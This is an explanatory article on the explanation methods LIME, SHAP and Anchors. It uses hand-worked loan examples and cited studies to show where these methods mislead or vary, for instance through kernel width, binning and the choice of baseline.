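# Flat explanations of model decisions with LIME, SHAP and Anchors, and where they fall short

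## What a flat explanation is

LIME, SHAP and Anchors are methods for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model, such as the approval of one loan application or the label on one film review. They date from 2016 to 2018, and people use them on models too large to read, such as neural networks and ensembles of several hundred trees. With a small decision tree, anyone can follow the path from top to bottom and see why an input ended up where it did, but in these larger models the path is too long to follow. The three methods work without looking inside the model. A program feeds the model altered copies of the input, records the outputs, and condenses the record into a few numbers or a short rule.

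*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, defines explaining a prediction as presenting text or pictures that give a qualitative understanding of how the parts of an input relate to the prediction. In its example, a model predicts flu, and LIME returns a short list of the patient's symptoms with weights. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare the list with what she knows about the illness. The definition does not cover the steps between the input and the prediction.

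Each method returns a different kind of explanation. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) returns the weights of a simple model, usually a linear one, that imitates the original model near the input being explained. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which returns one number per input feature. These numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and the output expected when no features are known. Anchors, from the same three researchers as LIME, returns an if-then rule that is enough, with high probability, to fix the prediction whatever values the other features take. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, applied it to a model that classifies loans from the Lending Club website as good or bad. Under one of the resulting rules, the model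 predicts a bad loan if the credit score is 649 or below on the FICO scale, which American lenders use.

### The basic terms

A feature is an input that an explanation refers to. In a table of loan applications, it is a column. In text, it is usually the presence of a word, even when the model computes on long vectors of numbers that represent words, because people cannot read the vectors.

An explanation is local if it concerns one prediction and global if it concerns the model's behaviour overall. Ribeiro and colleagues point out in the LIME paper that a feature that matters a great deal across all inputs may not matter for a particular one, and vice versa. A model may go through many internal steps to make one prediction. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) counts a model with recurrent or iterative computation as a plain input-output case if it is judged by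 a single prediction. The paper contrasts this with an AI agent, where the thing to explain is a trajectory, the whole sequence of observations, reasoning steps and actions in a run.

A method is model-agnostic if it only needs to query the model. Such a method can be used on any model, including one that a supplier will not open, but, as *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) points out, it ignores how the model works inside. SHAP also has versions that use the internals of particular kinds of model, mostly for speed. Perturbations are the altered copies of the input that a model-agnostic method sends to the model.

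An attribution is a number that measures how much credit one feature gets for a prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the term only for splitting a single prediction into contributions per feature, and treats rules, similar examples and counterfactuals ("with a guarantor the answer would have been yes") as other kinds of explanation. By that definition, LIME and SHAP produce attributions, but Anchors does not. The survey also warns against treating an attribution as a causal effect. It is one only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state.

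Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model does. It is easy to confuse with plausibility, which *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2022) defines as agreement with human judgement. A bank officer may find an explanation sensible even when it is wrong about the model. An explanation usually cannot be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model, so the LIME paper requires only that it match the model's behaviour near the input.

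### Three loan models

A lender asks each applicant three yes/no questions: whether they have a steady income (I), collateral (C), and a guarantor who would pay if the applicant defaults (G). A yes is 1 and a no is 0. Suppose there are three candidate models.

Model A first computes a quantity called "secured", which is 1 if the loan has collateral, a guarantor or both. It then approves the loan if the applicant has a steady income and "secured" is 1.

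Model B has no such quantity. It approves if either of two routes holds, income with collateral or income with a guarantor.

The scorecard approves nothing outright. It adds 4/6 for income, 1/6 for collateral and 1/6 for a guarantor, and outputs the total.

With three yes/no inputs there are only eight possible applicants, so the complete behaviour of all three models fits in a small table.

| Income | Collateral | Guarantor | Model A | Model B | Scorecard |
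|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4/6 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The applicant whose result needs explaining has a steady income, collateral and a guarantor, so every model outputs 1 and the output alone cannot distinguish them. Perturbing the input begins to separate them. Without the steady income, Models A and B both fall to 0, while the scorecard falls only to 1/3. Without the collateral, A and B stay at 1 because the guarantor still secures the loan, while the scorecard falls to 5/6.

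"Take away" here means changing a yes to a no. That is the obvious choice for this example, but one could instead replace the applicant's answer with answers drawn from other applicants, and the results would then depend on how common collateral is among them. Sarpong and Commey say that for attributions built on the same theory as SHAP, choosing what an absent feature means is often the most consequential decision a modeller makes.

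### Where the word "flat" comes from

*Deep Argumentative Explanations* (Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2020) uses "flat" to criticize existing methods, including LIME and SHAP, for describing the role of input features in an output "without indicating how" the output comes about. The paper proposes explanations of neural networks that include the hidden layers. A flat explanation in this sense relates inputs directly to the output and leaves out the steps between them. For Model A, it would connect income, collateral and guarantor with the approval but omit the intermediate step, "secured".

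An explanation is flat if it describes a decision in terms of the input alone, even if the method that produced it looks inside the model. The list of flat methods in Albini and colleagues also includes Grad-CAM, which uses gradients inside an image network to draw a heat map over the picture. Grad-CAM has full access to the hidden layers, but its explanation refers only to the input. A method that can only query a model is limited to flat explanations, because it has no hidden quantities to report. Rago, Albini and colleagues (2020) make this argument in *Influence-Driven Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers*, where they group Anchors with LIME and SHAP as methods confined to relations between inputs and outputs. Anchors gives a rule instead of scores, but its explanations are just as flat.

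Some methods report how features act together, for instance by scoring whole phrases as well as single words. Albini and colleagues call these methods flat too, because they report interactions only among input features.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, who had both worked on the 2020 paper, later used "flat" differently, to describe a plain list of features and weights that disregards how the features relate to one another. Their model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum to a probability. It has no hidden layer for an explanation to leave out, so "flat" can only refer to the missing relations between features.

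*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), a preprint on forecasting models, applies the word "flat" to the computation behind an explanation rather than to the explanation itself. A method is flat if it scores each input without holding fixed the other inputs through which its influence might run. Suppose yesterday's temperature partly determines today's, and a model forecasts tomorrow's from today's alone. Yesterday's value should then get no credit. The preprint claims that the usual methods confuse such indirect influence with direct influence, but its own test on a small version of this case only partly supports the claim. KernelSHAP, the model-agnostic form of SHAP, correctly gave the earlier value 0.00, as did all four gradient-based methods. Of two other methods adapted to time series, ShapTime gave it 1.27 and TS-MULE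 gave it 0.01, which is hard to count as much of a failure.

KernelSHAP and the gradient methods went wrong on another model, which matches the first on every input the data can contain and differs only on impossible combinations. On that model, KernelSHAP gave the earlier value 0.20. This is good evidence that perturbations can produce unrealistic inputs, which is a real problem but a different one from leaving out the steps inside a model. The indirect influence in the temperature case is between two inputs in the world and does not involve the model.

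The 2020 sense is the most useful of the three for LIME, SHAP and Anchors because it applies to all three methods, regardless of how each computes its result. The 2022 sense is also useful because it covers something else that a list of scores can leave out.

### Interactions among features

An interaction is what remains of a joint effect after subtracting the features' separate effects. In Model A, removing either the applicant's collateral or the guarantor alone changes nothing, but removing both turns the approval into a refusal. The separate effects are both 0 and the joint effect is 1, so the whole joint effect is interaction. In the scorecard, the separate effects are 1/6 each and the joint effect is 2/6, so there is no interaction. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019) measures interaction in language models the same way, as the importance of a combined phrase minus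 the summed importance of its two parts.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni give an example in which ignoring such relations leads a reader to the wrong reason. Their classifier judges whether a restaurant review is positive. Four patterns match the review "There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant." The presence of a positive word ("better") contributes 1.2, and the phrase "hot sausages" contributes 0.5. The word "nothing" contributes −0.4, and "nothing" followed shortly by a positive word contributes −0.9. With a constant of −0.1, the total is 0.3, which converts to a probability of about 0.57 that the review is positive.

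A list ranked by weight puts "better" first. But the pattern for "nothing" followed by a positive word cancels most of that weight, and the two authors conclude that "hot sausages" tips the result. The arithmetic supports this conclusion. Removing "hot sausages" lowers the total to −0.2 and flips the prediction to negative. Removing "better" takes away both its 1.2 and the pattern's −0.9, since the pattern needs a positive word to match. The total is then exactly 0, a probability of 0.5, which the classifier's usual convention still counts as positive.

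Each number in the ranked list is faithful to the model because it is exactly the term that the model adds. The list still misleads a reader who uses the ranking to guess what would change the outcome, which is a large part of what people want explanations for.

### Intermediate steps

An intermediate step is a quantity, such as "secured" in Model A, that the system computes from the inputs and uses to reach its output. Rago and colleagues describe another in a small classifier that decides whether to play outside, given wind, temperature and air pressure. The classifier first predicts from temperature and pressure whether it is raining, then decides about playing from the wind, the temperature and the predicted rain. Pressure affects the decision only through the predicted rain. A flat explanation can give pressure a score for the decision, but it leaves out rain, although most people would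 give "it will probably rain" as the reason.

They also conclude that two very different systems can receive identical explanations, which they call undesirable. Models A and B are such a pair. Their columns in the table match in all eight rows, so any method that depends only on the models' outputs must explain both in the same way if it makes the same queries of both.

Not everyone regards this as a defect. Sarpong and Commey list implementation invariance among the standard axioms of attribution. It requires that models with the same outputs on all inputs receive the same attributions. This makes sense for an applicant who wants to know whether she would still get the loan without the guarantor. A and B give her the same answer, so different explanations would only confuse her. The difference between A and B does matter to an engineer. If the lender decides that a certain kind of guarantor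 no longer makes a loan secured, the engineer can change the step in A that computes "secured", but B has no such step. Similarly, an auditor can check whether A treated this loan as secured by reading a stored value, but the question has no definite meaning for B.

The disagreement is partly about what faithfulness should require. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* distinguishes two standards. The common, output-centred standard counts an explanation as faithful if altering the features it ranks high changes the output more than altering the features it ranks low. A structure-centred standard also requires the explanation to reproduce the structure of the model's computation. An explanation of Model A that never mentions "secured" can do well on the first standard but cannot meet the second.

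More queries can reveal a model's interactions, but not its intermediate steps. Removing collateral and guarantor together was enough to find the interaction in Model A. The table already contains every interaction that income, collateral and guarantor have in either model, yet the columns for A and B are identical. To find out that A computes "secured", someone has to inspect the model's internals, or its builder has to make that value visible.

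## Explaining a decision with LIME

LIME fits a simple model, called the surrogate model, near an input, and the surrogate's weights are the explanation. A linear surrogate cannot approximate a large neural network everywhere, but it may do so well enough for inputs similar to the one being explained, as a straight line can follow a short stretch of a curve.

### The procedure

The version in the original paper runs as follows.

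1. Choose an interpretable representation, which is a list of on/off features that a person can read, such as the words of a review. The original input has every feature on.
2. Make perturbations by switching off random subsets of these features, and translate each one back into the format the model accepts.
3. Query the model on every perturbation. For a classifier, record the probability of one class. Each further class needs its own explanation.
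4. Give each perturbation a weight that falls with its distance from the original input.
5. Select the K features that will appear in the explanation.
6. Fit a linear model to the recorded outputs, using those K features and the weights from step 4.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal as an optimization problem:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimizes L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model, x is the input, and G is the set of surrogates simple enough to read. L measures how badly a candidate surrogate g imitates f near x, and Ω(g) measures how complicated g is. The explanation ξ(x) is the surrogate with the smallest total. For L, they use a weighted squared loss:

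L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the perturbations. Each one appears in two forms: z is the version that goes into the model, and z′ is the row of ones and zeros that records which features are on. The term in brackets is the gap between the model's output and the surrogate's. The weight πₓ(z) comes from an exponential kernel:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance and σ is the kernel width, which sets the size of the neighbourhood. A perturbation at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance gets 0.02.

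In this version, Ω is zero if the surrogate has at most K non-zero weights and infinite otherwise, which limits the explanation to K features. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so the program uses the Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes large weights and sets many of them to zero. The program lowers the penalty until K features have non-zero weights, then refits those weights by least squares.

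### Text, images and tables

How LIME switches a feature off depends on the type of data. For text, the features are the distinct words of the document. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) reports that the public LIME code first chooses at random how many words to delete, with every number equally likely, and then picks the words at random. It deletes every occurrence of each chosen word. If "good" appears ten times in a review, all ten are deleted together, so the explanation cannot show which of them affected the model's decision.

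For images, the features are superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The code tosses a fair coin for each patch and, by default, paints the switched-off ones in their own average colour, according to Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*

Tables need a less direct scheme because there is no obvious way to switch off a salary. The code divides each numeric column into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data. A feature is on if the value falls in the same bin as the applicant's, and off otherwise. To make a perturbation, the code picks a bin at random for each column and draws a number from inside it. The explanation gives weights to ranges, such as "salary between 30,000 and 42,000". *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) points out that the code draws every column independently,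 so the perturbations don't preserve correlations in the training data and may include, for example, a 22-year-old with thirty years of employment.

| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | a distinct word | a superpixel | same bin as the input |
| Switched off | word deleted throughout | patch in its average colour | value from another bin |
| Distance | cosine | cosine | Euclidean, on the on/off features |
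| Default number of perturbations | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

### The loan application by hand

With only three yes/no features, we don't need to sample. The applicant has income, collateral and a guarantor, and switching these off in every possible combination gives the eight rows of the table in the previous section. Suppose all eight rows get equal weight and K is 3.

In this balanced case, each coefficient is the average output with the feature on minus the average output with it off. In Model A, the average is 3/4 with income and 0 without it, so income has a coefficient of 0.75. The average is 2/4 with collateral and 1/4 without it, so collateral has a coefficient of 0.25, as does the guarantor. The intercept is −0.25.

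The coefficients can also be read directly. Collateral's coefficient is 0.25 because adding collateral changes Model A's answer in one of four backgrounds, when the applicant has income but no guarantor. Removing collateral from the actual application changes nothing, so a method that removes one feature at a time would give it no credit. Ribeiro and colleagues saw this difference in a test on models that used at most ten known features per prediction. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average, while a method that removed features one by one did substantially worse on decision trees.

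For the full application, the surrogate gives 1, which matches Model A's output. For income alone, it gives 0.5, but Model A refuses the application. The usual summary of such errors is R-squared, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. For Model A, it is 0.73.

The same calculation on the scorecard gives 0.67 for income and 0.17 each for collateral and guarantor, with an R-squared of 1. The two lists of coefficients are similar, and a loan officer who saw only them would think the models work the same way. The local fit shows that Model A does not simply add up its inputs, but not what it does instead.

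A conjunction of many features is even harder for LIME to explain. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a detector that outputs 1 only if every part of a shape is visible. If the shape extends over p superpixels, LIME gives each one a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1). For five superpixels that is 1/16, even though hiding any one of them changes the output from 1 to 0. If all samples were weighted equally, the linear fit would have an R-squared of only 0.16. For an exclusive-or of two features, both coefficients are zero.

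Published LIME charts often leave out both the intercept and the fit. In the primer *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) show one for a heart-disease patient whom a random forest rates as low risk. A flat ST slope, a reading from an exercise electrocardiogram, contributes +0.19. The absence of chest pain during exercise contributes −0.13, the type of chest pain −0.02, and two other features have small effects in opposite directions. They present these numbers as the explanation of the low risk, but the three reported contributions add up to +0.04, so the low prediction has to come from the intercept or from features outside the top five. They also warn that LIME's contributions do not sum to the difference between a prediction and a baseline.

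### What people did with the explanations

The original paper's best-known text example is a classifier that sorts posts from old internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanations showed that the classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

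To see how much this mattered, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% on these pages. A second version, trained after they had removed many such words by hand, scored lower on the original test set (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). They then asked crowd workers, 100 for each explanation method, which of the two classifiers would do better in the real world. The workers saw explanations of six documents, with up to six words in each. Most chose correctly both with LIME and with the simpler method that removes words one at a time, although LIME came out ahead. The result supports showing people the influential words, but it is weaker evidence for LIME in particular.

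In another experiment, workers with no machine-learning background marked words for deletion, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. Each person spent an average of 3.6 minutes per round, and after three rounds the classifier was more accurate on the web pages.

For the husky and wolf study, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight were correct, one was a husky on snow labelled "wolf", and one was a wolf without snow labelled "husky". The students then saw the same ten with LIME's explanations.

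| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a feature it may use | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study had no control group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look. It was also an easy case for LIME, since the classifier had one flaw and a patch of the image could show it. By contrast, the paper notes that no set of patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone covers the whole image.

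The paper also warns more generally that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, "there may not be a faithful explanation" among sparse linear models. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the perturbations and showing the estimate to the user. For Model A, that means printing the 0.73 next to the coefficients.

### Kernel width

The loan calculation gave all eight rows equal weight, which corresponds to an infinitely wide kernel. LIME's public code for tabular data weights each row by exp(−D²/2ν²), where ν is the kernel width and D² is the number of features switched off. Here is Model A again at three widths.

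| Width ν | Income | Collateral | Guarantor | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

At a narrow width, rows with a single change carry most of the weight, and in those rows losing the collateral makes no difference, so its coefficient shrinks. The fit also improves, so anyone who chose the width with the best R-squared would get the explanation in which the coefficients for collateral and guarantor are close to zero. None of the three explanations is wrong, but they describe neighbourhoods of different sizes, and the user has to decide which one the question is about.

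The 1.5 in the table is the default for three features according to Garreau and von Luxburg, who use the formula √(0.75*d*), where *d* is the number of features. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives the default as 0.75√*d*, which is 1.3 here. The coefficients barely differ in this example, but the disagreement is a good reason to report the value rather than just write "default".

An unlucky width can also make LIME miss a feature that the model uses. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, tested a simplified LIME on the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further features that the function ignores. At a width of 1, x₁ and x₂ got coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, even though they affect the function equally strongly, and the unused features got roughly zero. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ became zero.

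The bins and weights together cause this. The coefficient of x₂ measures the difference between the weighted average output inside the input's bin and the average outside it. The weights shift the centre of the perturbations from the average of the data towards the input, and a narrower kernel shifts it further. At one kernel width, the centre lands exactly in the middle of the bin. The average of x₂ is then the same inside and outside the bin, so the coefficient is zero.

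The same two researchers qualify this result in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. The simplified version measured distance between the raw values, whereas the default code only counts the features that have left their bins. With the default code, they found that the width has no effect on LIME's coefficients when the model being explained is linear, but still affects them when it is non-linear. When they varied the width for a model trained on wine data, the coefficient of one feature changed sign.

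Mardaoui and Garreau found the same thing in text. The word "came" in one document had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They call the default width for text, 0.25, unsatisfactory in many respects, but know of no principled way to choose a width. Garreau and von Luxburg are content with the default for tables. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists tuning the width among LIME's main limitations, particularly when there are many features.

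### Bins, removal and K

In LIME's default code for tabular data, the number of bins can push coefficients to zero, as the width did in the simplified version. Garreau and von Luxburg tested a linear model of ten features, with data spread evenly between −10 and 10 and an input near the middle. LIME returned sensible coefficients with four bins per feature, but nearly all of them were zero with five. When there are five bins, the middle bin and the other four combined are both centred on 0, so the coefficient has no difference to measure.

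Bins also limit how local the explanation can be. Two applicants whose values fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if one salary is at the bottom of the range and the other at the top. But two applicants with almost equal salaries on either side of a boundary can get quite different explanations. Users can add bins to make the ranges narrower, or turn binning off.

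For images, LIME's explanation depends on how patches are removed. If a patch of clear sky is a uniform blue, painting it in its average colour leaves it unchanged, so its coefficient will be near zero even if the model depends heavily on the blue. Garreau and Mardaoui derive this from their formula for LIME's coefficients. Replacing patches with a fixed colour, which LIME's code also allows, avoids the problem unless the patch is already that colour.

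The choice of K can change what the reader learns about the decision. For Model A with equal weights, K = 1 leaves only income, and R-squared falls to 0.60. With K = 2, the explanation also includes either collateral or the guarantor. These two have identical effects, so with randomly sampled perturbations, which one appears depends on chance, and a second run may well show the other.

### Variation between runs

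In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) measured this kind of variation on artificial data. A decision tree divided the data into six regions. Within each region, three of the eight features determined the label, and the researchers knew which three. They trained a random forest on the data, ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region, and recorded the top three features each time.

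The selections varied from run to run. More seriously, in several regions LIME mostly chose the features that the tree used to divide the data into regions, and missed the ones that mattered within them. For one point, the researchers reduced the spread of the perturbations to a tenth, and LIME then picked out the three correct features. The spread controls where the perturbations fall and is separate from the kernel width, which controls how much they count. The original result describes a larger neighbourhood than the user had in mind, but it is not exactly wrong, because predictions for perturbations that cross into other regions do depend on the dividing features.

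Zhang and colleagues identify three sources of uncertainty: random sampling, sensitivity to settings, and variation in how credible the model looks across inputs. The third is arguably not a fault of LIME. In their example, which uses a text classifier with 92% accuracy, LIME repeatedly selected relevant words such as "crypto" for one document but selected uninformative words for another. If the classifier does rely on uninformative words in the second document, LIME is right to list them.

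They also trust some LIME explanations too readily. They trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial system that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and ran LIME 50 times on each of two defendants. Because the same features, including race and age, kept coming up, they call the explanations trustworthy. But agreement between runs only rules out sampling noise. A surrogate that fits badly can still return the same coefficients every time, as happens in the calculation for Model A.

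### Remedies

Sampling noise is the easiest problem to reduce. Garreau and his co-authors prove for text, images and tables that LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of perturbations grows. The guarantee is of little practical use because, for images, the number of perturbations it requires contains the factor e^(4/ν²), which is about 6 × 10²⁷ at the default width of ν = 0.25. In their experiments, though, 1,000 perturbations were enough to bring the coefficients close to the predicted values.

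*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) generates 200 perturbations per input, far fewer than the default, and weights them with a kernel of width 0.1. With a kernel this narrow, few of the 200 will have enough weight to influence the result unless the perturbations are very small. It is better to repeat the explanation and report how much the results vary. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy systems, runs LIME ten times per input with different random seeds, measures the variance of the coefficients, and also reports the average local R-squared.

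Other remedies change how the perturbations are sampled. *ABLE* (2025) lists GLIME, CALIME and USLIME as variants with better sampling, and itself builds the local model from adversarial pairs. An adversarial point is an input altered slightly so that the model's prediction changes, so it lies close to the boundary the explanation should describe. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) maintain a website alongside their survey, *Which LIME should I trust?*, to keep track of the many variants.

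A third group of methods replaces the linear surrogate, since better sampling cannot help if a straight line is the wrong shape. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* introduces HF-LIME, which samples from a ball around the input and fits a surrogate made of joined line segments. Its errors were significantly lower than those of LIME on every dataset and classifier tested. Some of that gain is expected because a more flexible surrogate usually fits more closely, but the resulting explanation is harder to understand than a list of weights.

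*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses trees instead. For the loan application, even an ordinary decision tree would be a clear improvement. It would split on income first, then collateral, then the guarantor, and would reproduce all eight of Model A's answers with an R-squared of 1. It would also show that collateral matters only when there is no guarantor, which the three coefficients could not show. However, the same tree fits Model B equally well, and it does not contain the quantity "secured".

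## Explaining a decision with SHAP

SHAP's scores for one input add up to the difference between the model's output and the base value, which is the output expected when no feature is known. SHAP divides this difference among the features using a rule from cooperative game theory, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s for splitting a group's earnings among its members. Unlike LIME, SHAP has no kernel width to tune, but its scores depend heavily on the values used to replace absent features.

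### The Shapley value

Suppose we add the features of an application one at a time. Each feature gets credit for any change in the model's output when we add it. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

For Model A, suppose that a feature counts as a "no" until it arrives. The applicant's three features can arrive in six orders.

| Order of arrival | Income | Collateral | Guarantor |
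|---|---|---|---|
| income, collateral, guarantor | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| income, guarantor, collateral | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| collateral, income, guarantor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| collateral, guarantor, income | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| guarantor, income, collateral | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| guarantor, collateral, income | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Model A approves the loan once income and one form of security are present. In each order, the feature that completes this pair gets all the credit, and income completes it in four of the six orders.

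These averages are exactly the scorecard's weights. The scorecard adds the same amount for a feature whenever it arrives, so its Shapley values are also 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The two models give different outputs for six of the eight possible applicants, yet this applicant gets the same explanation from both. With LIME, the R-squared at least hinted at the difference. SHAP's scores always add up to the right total, so they carry no such warning. (SHAP interaction values, which also score pairs of features, would tell the two models apart.)

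The usual formula groups together the orders that give the same credit:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out feature i, where a coalition is a set of features treated as present. There are n features in total and |S| in the coalition. The value function v gives the output for each coalition, so the second bracket is the change in output when i is added to S. The first bracket is the share of feature orderings in which the features in S, and no others, come before i. For income in Model A, the change is 1 when S is collateral alone, guarantor alone, or both. Those coalitions have shares of 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which add up to 2/3.

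### Turning a model into a game

A model normally accepts only complete inputs, so it has no output when, for example, only income is known. Someone therefore has to choose a value function that defines the output for such partial inputs. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, compare 24 algorithms and find three main approaches.

- Baseline: replace the absent features with one fixed set of values, as in the calculation above.
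- Marginal: take the absent features' values from many rows of background data, whatever the present features are, and average the outputs.
- Conditional: average only over values that go with the present features. If the applicant is 17, for example, the absent "education" can't be a doctorate.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. Because it is hard to compute, they suggested treating the features as independent, which gives the marginal version. In the loan example, the two versions give the same values if all eight applicants are equally likely.

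With that background, Model A's base value is 3/8, because it approves three of the eight applicants. Knowing only that the applicant has collateral raises the average output to 1/2. Knowing only her income raises it to 3/4, and knowing both raises it to 1. Collateral adds nothing to coalitions that already contain the guarantor, so its SHAP value is (1/3)(1/2 − 3/8) + (1/6)(1 − 3/4) = 1/12.

The table compares this background with two single baselines.

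| Background data | Model | Base value | Income | Collateral | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "no" to everything | Model A | 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| | Scorecard | 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| all eight applicants | Model A | 3/8 | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| | Scorecard | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| income only | Model A | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| | Scorecard | 2/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The models and the applicant are the same in every row, so income's score in Model A falls from 2/3 to 0 only because the background changes. The top rows show why the applicant got the loan when someone with nothing would not. The bottom rows compare her with someone who has an income but no security, so her income can't explain the difference. The scorecard and Model A have the same scores against the first background but different scores against the other two.

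Even a baseline that looks neutral can make the explanation depend on how the data are coded. Chen and colleagues explain a linear model's prediction for a man using a baseline of all zeros. His gender gets a score of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if they are coded as 1, although the model's prediction is the same. Averaging over background data avoids this problem, but the user still has to choose whom to include. Comparing an older man's mortality risk with that of other older men gives a different explanation from comparing it with everyone's.

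### What the uniqueness result guarantees

The main theoretical argument for SHAP is a theorem in Lundberg and Lee's paper. It concerns three properties.

- Local accuracy: the base value and the scores add up to the model's output for the input.
- Missingness: a feature that is missing from the input gets a score of zero. In a film review, this means a word that does not occur in the review.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before, its score does not fall.

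For a given value function, Shapley values are the only additive scores with all three properties. Lundberg and Lee conclude that other additive methods, including LIME with its usual kernel, violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

The theorem does not determine which value function to use. All three sets of scores for Model A in the table have the three properties, each for its own value function. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) points out that the scores depend only on the model's outputs for inputs that the chosen rule for absent features can produce. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the model's behavior on other inputs. With the income-only baseline, the program never queries the model about anyone without an income, so the lender could start approving all of those people and the explanation would stay the same.

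With a conditional value function, SHAP can give a nonzero score to a feature the model never uses, because that feature can change coalitions' values through its correlation with a used one. Missingness is easy to misread as ruling this out. SHAP gives zero to a feature that changes no coalition's value, and Chen and colleagues separate axioms like this, about the game, from axioms about the model.

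Local accuracy also does not mean that the scores show what would happen if the applicant's circumstances changed. With "no" as the baseline, collateral and guarantor each score 1/6 in Model A, but an applicant who lost only one of them would still be approved.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP estimates the scores by fitting a linear surrogate, as LIME does, but with a kernel derived from the Shapley formula. The program chooses coalitions, fills in the absent features from the background data, and averages the model's outputs for each coalition. It then fits a linear model to those averages by weighted least squares. The coefficients are the SHAP scores. The weight of a coalition S is

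π(S) = (n − 1) / [ (n choose |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

where "n choose |S|" is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty coalition and the full one, so in practice the program forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on those two.

The loan example can be worked by hand. Using "no" for absent features, the surrogate must give 0 for the empty coalition and 1 for the full one. The other six coalitions each get a weight of 1/3. If collateral and guarantor each have a coefficient of c, income must have 1 − 2c. The squared errors on the six coalitions then add up to 12c² − 4c + 1, which is smallest at c = 1/6. The coefficients are therefore 2/3 for income and 1/6 each for collateral and guarantor, as before.

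The difference from LIME's equal-weight coefficients (0.75, 0.25 and 0.25) comes entirely from forcing the surrogate through the two extreme rows.

With more features, the kernels differ more. LIME's weights fall steadily with distance from the input, whereas KernelSHAP's are high for the smallest and largest coalitions and low for those in between. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine features has a weight of 0.1, and a coalition of five has a weight of about 0.0014.

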